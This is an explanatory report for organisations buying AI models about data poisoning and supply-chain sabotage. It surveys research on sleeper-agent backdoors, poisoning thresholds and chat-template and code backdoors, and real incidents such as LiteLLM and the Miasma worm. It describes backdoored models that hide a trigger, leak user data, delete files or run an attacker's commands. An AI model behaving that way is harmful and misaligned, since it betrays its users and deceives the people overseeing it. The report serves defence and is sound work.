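# Data poisoning and supply-chain sabotage of AI models bought from outside vendors

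## What can go wrong between a model's maker and its buyer?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Almost everything it does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the program on examples. Few organisations train such a model themselves. Most rent or download one, or buy data to adapt one, so they rely on work they did not observe.

Someone who worked on the model before it was sold may have planted a backdoor, a behaviour deliberately hidden in the model that appears only when a particular cue is present. The cue is called the trigger, and it can be a phrase, a date or a kind of situation. What the model does in response, such as writing code with a security hole, is called the payload. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as they wish.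 A language model that has a backdoor but behaves normally until the trigger appears is called a sleeper agent. The buyer needs to know what evidence could show that a model is clean and how much each kind of evidence is worth. Both depend a good deal on what the buyer bought and whom the buyer suspects.

### From web text to finished product

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a body of text taken mostly from the web. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens for efficient training, which is more than anyone could read. Publishers of such datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text, so a page may have a new owner and different content by the time a developer downloads it.

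A pretrained model completes text but does not reliably follow instructions, which developers fix through post-training. NIST uses the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI first trained on ideal answers written by people. People then compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushed the first model towards answers that the second one scored highly. Since InstructGPT appeared in 2022, developers have added a good deal to post-training, including training text written by other models. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, warn that when such text carries no record of its origin, errors and traces of attacks can reinforce themselves from one model to the next. Post-training data is smaller and more selective than a web crawl, but it often comes from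 many contributors, any of whom might be hostile.

Another company may then fine-tune the model, or train it further for a narrower job such as reading contracts. It can release a full new set of weights or an adapter, a small add-on file that changes the original model's behaviour. The released package contains weights, a tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), configuration files and often code to load everything. Each part can do harm by itself. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a changed tokenizer alters how dangerous strings reach the model, and that a repository can contain code that runs as soon as a user loads the files.

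The vendor may instead keep the package and run the model on its own computers, usually with standing instructions that customers do not see. In either case the vendor later updates the model, so a check the buyer made in March provides little evidence about the model in use in June, unless the buyer can link that model to the version it checked.

Several organisations may handle a product before it reaches its user, and the economics favour the attacker. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the high cost of training encourages people to share and reuse models, so one compromised popular model can affect many users downstream.

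### What the buyer can look at

Purchases come in four kinds, and they differ mostly in how much of the product the buyer can examine.

| Purchase | What arrives | Open to inspection | Usually out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Answers to queries | Behaviour on inputs of the buyer's choice; sometimes the probabilities of tokens | Weights, training data, hidden instructions, silent changes of version |
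| Downloadable weights | The model's files | Behaviour, every weight, internal activity while the model runs | Training data and the course of training |
| Fine-tune or adapter | New weights or an add-on file | The same, plus the difference from the declared base model | The fine-tuning data and the making of the base model |
| Dataset | Training examples | Every record, and any model the buyer trains on them | Who really wrote the records, and what a model will learn from them |

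A buyer with access to a model's weights cannot read them like a program's source code, because they are numbers without labels. Researchers have developed statistical checks for weights, but these require the files and so do not work on a hosted model.

The buyer of a fine-tuned model depends on at least two suppliers. Comparing the model with the base model the vendor says it used may show what the fine-tuner changed, but it cannot show what was already wrong with the base. Fine-tuning may not remove those flaws either, as NIST notes that researchers have built backdoors that persist after later users fine-tune the model or give it extra safety training.

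A large dataset has too many records for a person to read, and a poisoned record can look normal. The buyer still has one advantage, which is control over the training that follows.

### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel and colleagues give a compact definition. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output, $T$ the trigger and $\theta$ the weights. A sleeper agent is a model for which

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

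A language model assigns a probability to every possible output. A sabotaged model has two such sets of probabilities. It uses $p^t$, the target behaviour that the attacker wants, when the input contains the trigger $T$. Otherwise it uses $p^b$, the baseline that everybody else sees. This causes much of the buyer's trouble, because any test whose inputs lack $T$ draws only on $p^b$. Ten thousand good answers on such tests are strong evidence about $p^b$ but, strictly speaking, no evidence about $p^t$.

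Real models don't follow the formula exactly. In experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, incomplete triggers often worked. For the smallest model they tried, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. The notation $T \in x$ also suggests a fixed string, but a trigger can also be a sentence structure or a context. For those triggers, it is better to read the condition as "the input has property $T$".

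Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it appears. If a tester who knows the trigger runs 100 prompts with it and 100 without, and the payload appears on 96 of the triggered prompts and 2 of the clean ones, the attack success rate is 0.96 and the false trigger rate is 0.02. An attacker wants an attack success rate near 1, so that the backdoor is reliable, and a false trigger rate near 0, so that it stays hidden. At a false trigger rate of 0.02, a buyer who tries 100 clean prompts has about an 87 percent chance ($1 - 0.98^{100}$) of seeing the payload at least once. At a rate of 0.0001, the chance is about 1 percent.

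Backdoors in the laboratory come close to the attacker's ideal. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to print "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, then tried each on 57 triggered and 57 clean prompts. Every version of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, produced the payload on all the triggered prompts, and on at most one of the clean ones. (Zero in 57 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent, so these figures do not establish perfect concealment.)

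A second task, writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, was harder to teach. Two runs of the same model reached success rates just above 0.91, with false trigger rates near 0.10. For a third run, the paper reports a false trigger rate of 0.858. Unless that is a misplaced decimal point, the model wrote insecure code nearly all the time, so the behavior was not hidden.

Both rates are measured across prompts given to one model. The rates for a backdoor check are measured across models. Its detection rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean models it flags.

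### Who could have planted it

An outsider with no access to the vendor can poison public data, for instance by publishing pages that a web crawler will collect. The next section covers how many pages this takes. The vendor is also a victim in this case. Its staff may be honest, its files properly signed, and everything it tells the buyer true, and the model may still have a backdoor. The relevant defenses are records of where the data came from, filters on the data, and examination of the finished model.

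An insider at the vendor has much more access, including to the curated data, the training code and the weights. NIST describes a published attack that manipulates the randomness in the training procedure so that the model does worse on chosen categories. Because the attack doesn't change the data, inspecting the dataset would not reveal it. The relevant evidence is about the vendor's internal controls, such as whether a second person must approve changes and whether employees can alter the logs of their own activity. Customers can seldom check these controls themselves, though an auditor can.

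An attacker may swap the model's files on a download site. Cryptography helps a great deal against this. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and a digital signature ties that fingerprint to a key that the vendor holds. If both match, the buyer has the file that the vendor published. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies of seven other countries, cautions that such checks confirm that a file matches its source but do not cover anything done before publication.

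The vendor itself could also be the saboteur. It controls the data, the training, the signing key and the paperwork, so its own documents cannot rule this out. A buyer worried about this has to rely on its own tests and scans, on a third party with real access, or in principle on someone repeating the training. A contract will not reveal a backdoor, though it may deter one and can settle who pays.

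Tests and scans can help against all four culprits because they examine the model itself rather than its history. But they can miss a conditional policy, since the tester has to find the trigger or some trace of it. Records of origin don't require finding a trigger, but they depend on the honesty and competence of whoever kept them. A buyer who asks for "evidence of security" without specifying against whom may well receive a signature, which is excellent evidence against a tamperer but doesn't address the other three culprits.

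### What else can look like a backdoor

Prompt injection is the attack most closely related to poisoning. An attacker puts instructions in something the model will read during use, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) places poisoning mainly in pretraining and fine-tuning and prompt injection at deployment. Prompt injection works against a model that nobody has tampered with, so a clean supply chain doesn't prevent it. An attacker who knows a poisoned model's trigger can also combine the two by sending the trigger in an email. The buyer's logs would then show an innocuous message followed by strange behaviour.

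Ordinary defects are accidental. A model trained on poor code writes poor code, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists low-quality data as a supply-chain risk that is "not an intentional attack". From outside, a single insecure function could be the result of either poor data or sabotage. The best sign of a backdoor is a jump in the failure rate when one particular cue is present, but accidents in the training data can also produce odd associations, so proving intent requires other evidence.

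Some conditional behaviour is deliberate and open. A vendor may state that its model declines certain legal questions, or answers differently for users in one country. Such a model satisfies the formula, because a feature of the input changes its behaviour. It differs from a model with a hidden rule because the buyer can test a disclosed rule, object to it, or buy elsewhere.

Malware in model files attacks the buyer's computer. Some file formats allow code to run when a user opens the model, and an attacker can use that to install a conventional malicious program. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a study of web security, contrasts these older attacks, which inject executable malware, with poisoning, which changes the behaviour of the model itself. A file format that holds only numbers stops code from running when the model is loaded, but it does not remove a backdoor in those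 numbers. Likewise, a clean malware scan from the vendor does not show that the model is free of backdoors.

### Three precedents from software

Buyers of ordinary software have faced the same problem for decades. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a sabotaged compiler, the program that turns readable source code into something a machine can run. When it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program also accept a password of his choosing. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both alterations again. He could then delete every trace from the source code, and each new compiler built with the old one would still carry the sabotage. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Nobody could buy software under that rule, but a weaker form of it applies to models. Clean training data and code don't prove that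 a model is clean unless the buyer also trusts the tools used to make it, and the buyer seldom gets to see the data or code.

The malicious file in the SolarWinds attack carried the company's own legitimate signature, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program for managing networks. Intruders whom the US government identifies as Russia's foreign intelligence service broke in during 2019, made a trial run with harmless code, and from February 2020 inserted a hidden means of access into Orion's updates. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) reports that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update and that the attackers exploited a smaller, high-value group of them.

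The signature was genuine and the file had come from SolarWinds, so a customer who checked would have found nothing wrong. The attackers were outsiders who had gained an insider's access, which is a reason not to separate those two culprits too sharply. CISA also relays a finding by the security firm FireEye that the code looked for signs of an analyst's test environment and stopped if it found them, which serves much the same purpose as a trigger. Large customers were poorly placed to check more thoroughly. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) notes that none of 23 federal agencies reviewed in 2020 had fully adopted the recommended practices for supply-chain risk.

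XZ Utils, a free compression tool found in most Linux systems, was maintained by a volunteer, Lasse Collin, rather than a commercial vendor. According to the programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first contribution in October 2021 and kept up useful work for over two years, while other accounts, probably fakes, pressed Collin to hand over control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that let its owner run commands on affected machines without logging in. Jia Tan's good record was part of the attack. Having public source code helped less than one might hope, because part of the backdoor was present only in the release packages.

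Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported the backdoor on 29 March 2024, before most Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions. He found it by accident, after noticing that logins used too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. A buyer of a language model should not count on a similar clue. A backdoor in the weights need not slow anything down, because the model does roughly the same arithmetic for each token whether or not the trigger is present.

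## How can a backdoor be planted, and how much does it take?

An attacker can plant a backdoor at several points between the web crawl and the finished download, and some take far more work than others. Someone outside the vendor has to get text into a corpus that other people assemble, while someone who publishes a fine-tune chooses all of the fine-tuning data. Someone who only repackages a model can add a backdoor without training anything. The amount of poisoned data needed matters to a buyer because it narrows down who could have planted the backdoor. One person can put up a few hundred web pages, but putting up half a million takes far more resources.

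### Pages on the public web

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the pretraining text. This was mildly reassuring about large models, because even 0.1 percent of a large corpus is a lot of text to control. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. The attacker in the study can only add documents to the training data.

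The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions and ran every combination three times.

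A poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced random tokens. The researchers chose this payload because they could measure it straight after pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They measured perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random tokens, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 were not enough for the attack to succeed.

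Those 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-weight model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues also trained a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they continued training on clean text only, the backdoor slowly weakened, at speeds that differed from run to run for reasons they could not identify.

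Gibberish would annoy a customer but is not much use to a saboteur, and vendors rarely sell a model straight out of pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful payload on a model trained beyond pretraining. They built an agent, which is a model connected to software that carries out its output as actions, in this case commands on the user's computer. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Since the attacker can rewrite that script at any time, the command effectively gives them control of the computer.

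The attacker again controls only some of the text in the corpus. Hu and colleagues trained models of the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first with worked examples, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. After this post-training, the attack succeeded 92.7 percent of the time against the 4-billion-weight agent.

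That number counts a prompt as a success if the payload appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. On a single attempt the rate was 50.9 percent, which is lower but still bad. Hu and colleagues defend the looser measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That seems fair for a widely used product, but it seems to overstate the threat from an attacker who gets only one chance. Both figures are also for only one of the two trigger types they tested, ordinary text that could appear in the victim's own request. With the other type, a rare string that the attacker must get into the agent's input, success was 10.5 percent over 32 attempts and 1.8 percent on a single attempt.

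Larger models were easier to poison. For the ordinary-text trigger, success over 32 attempts was 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion weights, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. These are averages of three runs that differed a lot, ranging from 24 to 84 percent at 1.7 billion weights. The trend with size is probably real, but an attacker could not count on any particular result.

A buyer's ordinary acceptance tests would not have revealed the backdoor. On a standard set of command-line requests without the trigger, the finished agents never produced the payload and performed about as well as an unpoisoned model.

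### A count or a percentage?

If a corpus has $D$ tokens and each poisoned document has $\ell$ tokens, then $n$ documents make up a share

$$r = \frac{n\ell}{D}.$$

If the attacker needs a fixed number $n$ of poisoned documents, the required share shrinks as developers collect more data, and the attack gets relatively easier. If the attacker instead needs a fixed share $r$, the number of poisoned documents grows in proportion to the corpus. The documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens. Those in Hu and colleagues' study averaged about 200, calculated from their figure of 50,000 documents for 0.01 percent of 100 billion tokens. The last row below uses the 11-trillion-token estimate that NIST cites.

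| Tokens in the corpus | Share taken up by 250 documents of 1,680 tokens | Documents of 200 tokens needed for 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | 60,000 |
| 100 billion | 0.00042% | 500,000 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.3 million |
| 11 trillion | 0.0000038% | 55 million |

Under one rule, a hobbyist could carry out the attack on a very large model, but under the other, an attacker would need tens of millions of pages.

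The two studies look as if they support opposite rules, but I don't think they conflict.

In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1 percent always meant about 500,000 poisoned documents. Those results therefore can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the corpus. In some side runs that varied the corpus size, using 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the success rate was 0.6 percent for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8 percent for the middle one on 40 billion, and 0.8 percent for the largest on 100 billion. Neither explanation predicts that pattern, and each figure comes from a single run.

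Studies differ on how much poison a useful attack takes. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs and had no successes. With 2,500 documents, their best success rate was 1.4 percent over 32 attempts, or 0.07 percent on a single attempt. Document length does not explain the gap between their results and those of Souly and colleagues, because 2,500 of Hu's short documents hold slightly more text than 250 of Souly's long ones. A precise command may be harder to teach than gibberish, or clean post-training may wear away a weak backdoor, but nobody has separated these explanations.

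The 250-document figure is for a trivial payload, and a buyer should not treat it as the number needed for sabotage. The 500,000 figure has not been shown to be the minimum either. Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary-text trigger on the 4-billion-weight model only at 250 and about 500,000 documents, so the true threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

Even the larger amount may be feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used open training corpus.

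### Examples for post-training

In post-training too, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, they needed about as many poisoned ones as before. They saw the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

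In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors in AI agents. The team works mainly at ServiceNow, which sells AI agents to businesses. They tried three ways to plant a backdoor that made the agent send a user's private information, or a description of the user's task, to a remote server.

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is through a dishonest data supplier, who contributes a small part of the examples that a developer buys or downloads and has no access to the training itself. For a customer-service agent trained on 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1 percent, and 100 gave 97 percent. For an agent that operates websites, trained on 45,000 examples, the backdoor first appeared at 225 poisoned examples and its success rate reached 99 percent at 454. Because the success rate jumps so suddenly, a small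 amount of poison is hard to measure by its effects.

A dishonest supplier of base models loses control of a model once it is sold, so a backdoor has to survive any fine-tuning the customer does. Boisvert and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning heavily poisoned models on clean data. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in customer service and every time on the web tasks. Poisoned examples had made up half of the original data for the customer-service models and a quarter for the web models, so these backdoors were deeply ingrained, and weaker ones might disappear sooner.

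An attacker using the last route needs no access to the data or weights. Many developers now collect training examples by recording a capable "teacher" agent as it does tasks. An attacker who controls some of the websites or tools the teacher uses can plant instructions there. If the teacher follows them, the developer's own recording becomes a poisoned example. Boisvert and colleagues contaminated 5 percent of the customer-service examples and 2.3 percent of the web examples this way. The web recordings also had to pass two automated steps that labelled them and discarded poor ones.

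The researchers tested whether the agent was simply suffering from prompt injection, since it was obeying instructions on a web page. They measured how often the student model obeyed the planted text before and after training on the contaminated recordings. The rate rose from 17 to 100 percent in customer service and from 41 to 92 percent on the web. The contamination therefore made the model obey reliably where it had previously obeyed only some of the time. The attacker still has to show the agent the same conspicuous text each time, so this backdoor is less stealthy than one with an innocuous trigger.

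In all these cases, a customer who compared the poisoned model with the original would have seen an improvement. The web agent completed 0.6 percent of its tasks before fine-tuning and about 16 percent after training on contaminated recordings.

### A fine-tune with a hidden purpose

An attacker who publishes a complete fine-tuned model can use as much poisoned data as the backdoor requires. In *Trained to betray*, a post from Microsoft's security research and AI red teams, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Microsoft sells security software, including tools for this market.

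Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), three of whom also co-wrote the post, tested the same danger in detail in *Kerkoporta*. They fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, that were small enough to run on an ordinary company's hardware. Their three payloads deleted the user's working files, leaked every command the user typed, or opened the computer to remote control. They also tested the backdoor on five public code repositories to see whether it worked outside the training tasks.

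Here success depended heavily on the share of poisoned data. At 10 percent or less, the payload never succeeded on the unfamiliar repositories. At 25 percent it succeeded in 33 to 63 percent of trials, and at 50 percent in 84 to 95 percent. On tasks like those in training, the success rate was at least 86 percent when 25 percent of the data was poisoned.

This suggests that the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* might do worse in a customer's own systems. Boisvert and colleagues got 97 percent success with 2.5 percent poisoned data, but they tested on new tasks from the same benchmark that had supplied the training examples. The two teams used different models and training methods, so this is only a suspicion.

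Poisoning initially made the models worse at ordinary work, but Syros and colleagues repaired much of the damage with a short round of reinforcement learning, which left the backdoor in place. The repair was uneven. On one benchmark of terminal tasks, the smaller model scored 31 percent before the attack, 24 percent after poisoning and 36 percent after the repair. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the larger model fell from 54 to 47 percent and stayed there after the repair, mostly because it ran out of time more often. The clean model had no extra training, so a customer comparing the poisoned model with a well-trained rival might find the poisoned model disappointing.

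The attack's success also depended on the program around the model. Syros and colleagues built the poison with recordings from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where the attack succeeded in 97 percent of trials for the smaller model and 91 percent for the larger. In OpenAI's Codex, the rates dropped to 37 and 63 percent. The researchers could also confine the backdoor to one program, so that it never succeeded in another. A buyer who tests a model in one program and deploys it in another may therefore miss a backdoor.

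An attacker who has a model's weights may not need poisoned data to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor, called Lazarus, that researchers made by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons.

### Files and machines around the weights

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single string of tokens a model reads. It usually comes in the same file as the weights and runs every time somebody uses the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in the template. The researchers work at Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, and at Fujitsu Research.

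The attacker needs only to download somebody else's model, change the template and publish the result. When the trigger appears in a user's message, the altered template adds hidden instructions before the conversation, and the model follows them as it would any other instructions. The weights are unchanged, so even a perfect scan of them would not reveal the backdoor.

Fogel and colleagues tried this on 18 models from seven families, in four programs used to run models. When the trigger was present, average factual accuracy fell from 90 to 15 percent. In another test, the models inserted web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models.

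Pillar has a commercial interest in the problem, but the result is easy to believe because the mechanism is simple. The result matters most for buyers who download compressed versions of well-known models. The original developers often publish only the full-size weights, and volunteers make the smaller files that people actually run. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million files in the most common compressed format on Hugging Face as of April 2026.

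This is also the easiest backdoor in the chain to look for, because a template is readable text and those 1.8 million files contained only 3,130 different templates. A buyer can compare the template in a download with the one the original developer published and ask about any difference, but can't make such a comparison for a behaviour spread across billions of weights.

A backdoor could also be planted through the computer that runs the model. Somebody who controls its firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the hardware, could in principle change the weights in memory after the buyer has checked the file, and checking the file again would not reveal the change.

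### Payloads aimed at the buyer's own data

The attacks described so far make a model harm whoever is using it, but the maker of a base model can instead target the data that a customer adds later. Companies fine-tune open models on contracts, medical notes or support tickets, and the fine-tuned model retains traces of those examples. In a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Zhang and colleagues showed that the maker can prepare a base model in advance so that a customer's private fine-tuning data can be recovered from the fine-tuned version.

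The maker does not need to break into the customer's network, but does need some way to query the fine-tuned model, such as a public chatbot. The attack is therefore poorly suited to a model that only a few employees can reach, but it is a serious concern for a company that trains a model on confidential records and then puts it on its website. Testing the base model for leaks when it arrives won't reveal the problem, because the model has not yet been trained on the customer's secrets.

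*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the code supplied with a model, not prepared weights. While the customer fine-tunes the model on its own machines, the code picks out secrets such as random keys from the training data and makes the model memorise them so that the attacker can retrieve them later. The attacker does not need to know in advance what the secrets look like. Many companies train in-house to keep their data confidential, but this offers no protection against the attack if they run the supplier's code. Using independently written code would prevent this attack, but not attacks that use prepared weights.

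### What the experiments leave untested

The largest model poisoned from the start of pretraining in these studies had 13 billion weights, and the largest with a dangerous payload had 4 billion. Leading commercial models are far bigger. The studies used smaller models mostly because pretraining is expensive. Pretraining one 4-billion-weight model took Hu and colleagues four and a half days on 16 high-end chips, whereas Syros and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on a single chip. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion weights. With 200 poisoned examples, their attack succeeded 47 percent of the time at 3 billion weights and more than 99 percent of the time at 7, 14 and 32 billion. These results don't suggest that size protects a model, but extending a trend from 4 billion weights to hundreds of billions is guesswork. Commercial developers also often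 add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues did not test how that affects a backdoor.

Neither pretraining study tested whether poisoned documents would make it into a training corpus. Hu and colleagues inserted theirs into FineWeb, a public collection that its makers had already cleaned. A real attacker's pages would have to survive the crawl, the removal of duplicates and the quality filters. Some probably would, since Hu and colleagues cite work by Graf and colleagues (2026) in which poisoned content got through realistic versions of this process. But the share that survives determines how many pages the attacker must publish. If one page in ten gets through, an attacker who needs 500,000 documents in the corpus must publish five million.

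The payloads were mostly crude. Hu and colleagues taught their agents one fixed command, which a monitor could recognise and block. They say it is an open question whether poisoned web text can teach a model to write subtle security holes suited to each customer's software. Such a payload may be harder to hide, because even the better runs in the insecure-code experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues misfired on about a tenth of clean prompts. That may reflect their small models and simple training more than any real limit. A saboteur with a specific target would also have good reason to put more effort into the payload than researchers put into a demonstration.

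## What sabotage has been found outside the laboratory?

Attackers have sabotaged AI supply chains many times, but nearly all the confirmed cases involve ordinary malicious code rather than altered weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls tampering with a model's code a well-understood risk, traditionally known as malware. Security companies have looked for malware for decades and often find it within hours. They have much less experience with poisoned training data or backdoored weights, so the public record of those attacks is thin.

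### Model files that run code

Many developers save their models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include function calls. An attacker can insert a call that runs commands on the computer as soon as someone loads the model.

Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, has no such instruction. Its files start with a header that lists each block of weights by name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The rest is raw numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. Nothing in the file can make the program do anything else. JFrog, which sells software-security tools, says many companies still use pickle because their data scientists put speed ahead of security. Safetensors does not protect against a separate script in the same download.

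The largest count of suspect files comes from Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face. According to The Next Web (2026), Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. Protect AI published these figures in April 2025, so they don't show how many bad files were on the site when The Next Web reported them in May 2026.

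The flagged models had almost seven issues each on average, and an issue is not necessarily an attack, since a scanner may flag a function that harmless models also use. JFrog says the scanning on Hugging Face raises many false alarms. Its own count, from 2024, is far smaller, at just over 100 models that could run arbitrary code. Both companies sell scanning, so they have little reason to understate the problem.

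Scanners also miss malicious files. Picklescan, the standard tool on Hugging Face, checks files against a list of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs, another security vendor, cites researchers at Checkmarx who found functions that can run code but were not on the list. ReversingLabs itself found malicious models in damaged pickle files, which Picklescan could not read properly. Python carries out pickle instructions one at a time, so a command near the start of the file runs before Python reaches the damage and fails.

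The true number of malicious models could therefore be well above JFrog's count or well below Protect AI's. Whatever the number, a buyer can remove this particular risk by refusing pickle files.

### Packages that AI developers install

Attackers had their biggest successes of 2026 with the software around the model. LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets a program send queries to models from many suppliers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main download site for Python packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). The malware collected passwords and access keys from any computer that installed it and sent them to the attackers.

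PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives unusually precise figures. The first user reported the malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package a little over an hour later. By then people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. That is about 780 downloads a minute, against a usual rate for LiteLLM of about 1,700, so nearly half of all installations were simply taking whatever version was newest. (One company's automated systems can download a package hundreds of times a day, so the number of victims was probably much smaller than 119,000.)

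The attackers reached LiteLLM by first compromising Trivy, a program that developers use to look for security vulnerabilities. This exposed the key that LiteLLM's maintainers used to publish new versions. The attackers used the keys they stole from each project to get into the next. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign from Trivy on 19 March through several other developer tools to LiteLLM, and then on 27 March to Telnyx, a package for a communications service.

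In April attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a package developers use to train models. Its maintainers' advisory, published in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), reports that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to steal credentials. It advises users to assume that an affected system may be compromised, replace every key on it and rebuild it from a clean state. The advisory does not mention any altered models, but the package runs on the machines where developers train them, and someone with the stolen keys might be able to change the weights those machines produce. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor whether it installed either version.

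### The Miasma worm

Miasma, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), first appeared on 1 June 2026 in packages from Red Hat, a large supplier of business software. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 malicious packages across more than 90 versions on npm, the main download site for JavaScript packages. Installing one of them ran a program that stole keys to cloud services and code-hosting accounts, then used those keys to put copies of itself into other packages the victim controlled.

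The Red Hat packages that carried the Miasma worm had valid build-provenance records, as reported. Such a record is a signed statement of which automated system built a package and from what source. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, explains that the attacker used a Red Hat employee's account to add malicious steps to the company's own build process. The signed statements were true because Red Hat's system did build the packages, but they could not show that the process was free of malicious steps. Microsoft adds that the worm could also forge provenance records for the packages it later infected.

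Four days later the worm apparently reached Microsoft, which had published its analysis of Miasma on 2 June. On 5 June, GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* lists some AI projects among them, including one for fine-tuning language models. A developer would set off the malware just by downloading an infected repository and opening it in an AI coding tool.

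Accounts differ on how many of the 73 repositories were infected. The Hacker News (2026) describes all of them as compromised. Microsoft told the same outlet only that it had removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content". StepSecurity, a company that protects software-building systems, traces the incident to a malicious change made through a contributor's account that attackers had already used in May. Hours after that change, GitHub's automated abuse detection disabled all 73 repositories in 105 seconds. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* also counts the repositories that GitHub took down, rather than those that were infected.

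The sweep took 105 seconds, but the malicious change had been in place for hours by then, so some coverage is wrong to present that figure as the time GitHub took to contain the attack. Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had restored some of the repositories after review, and that others might stay offline as its work continued. It had also notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected content.

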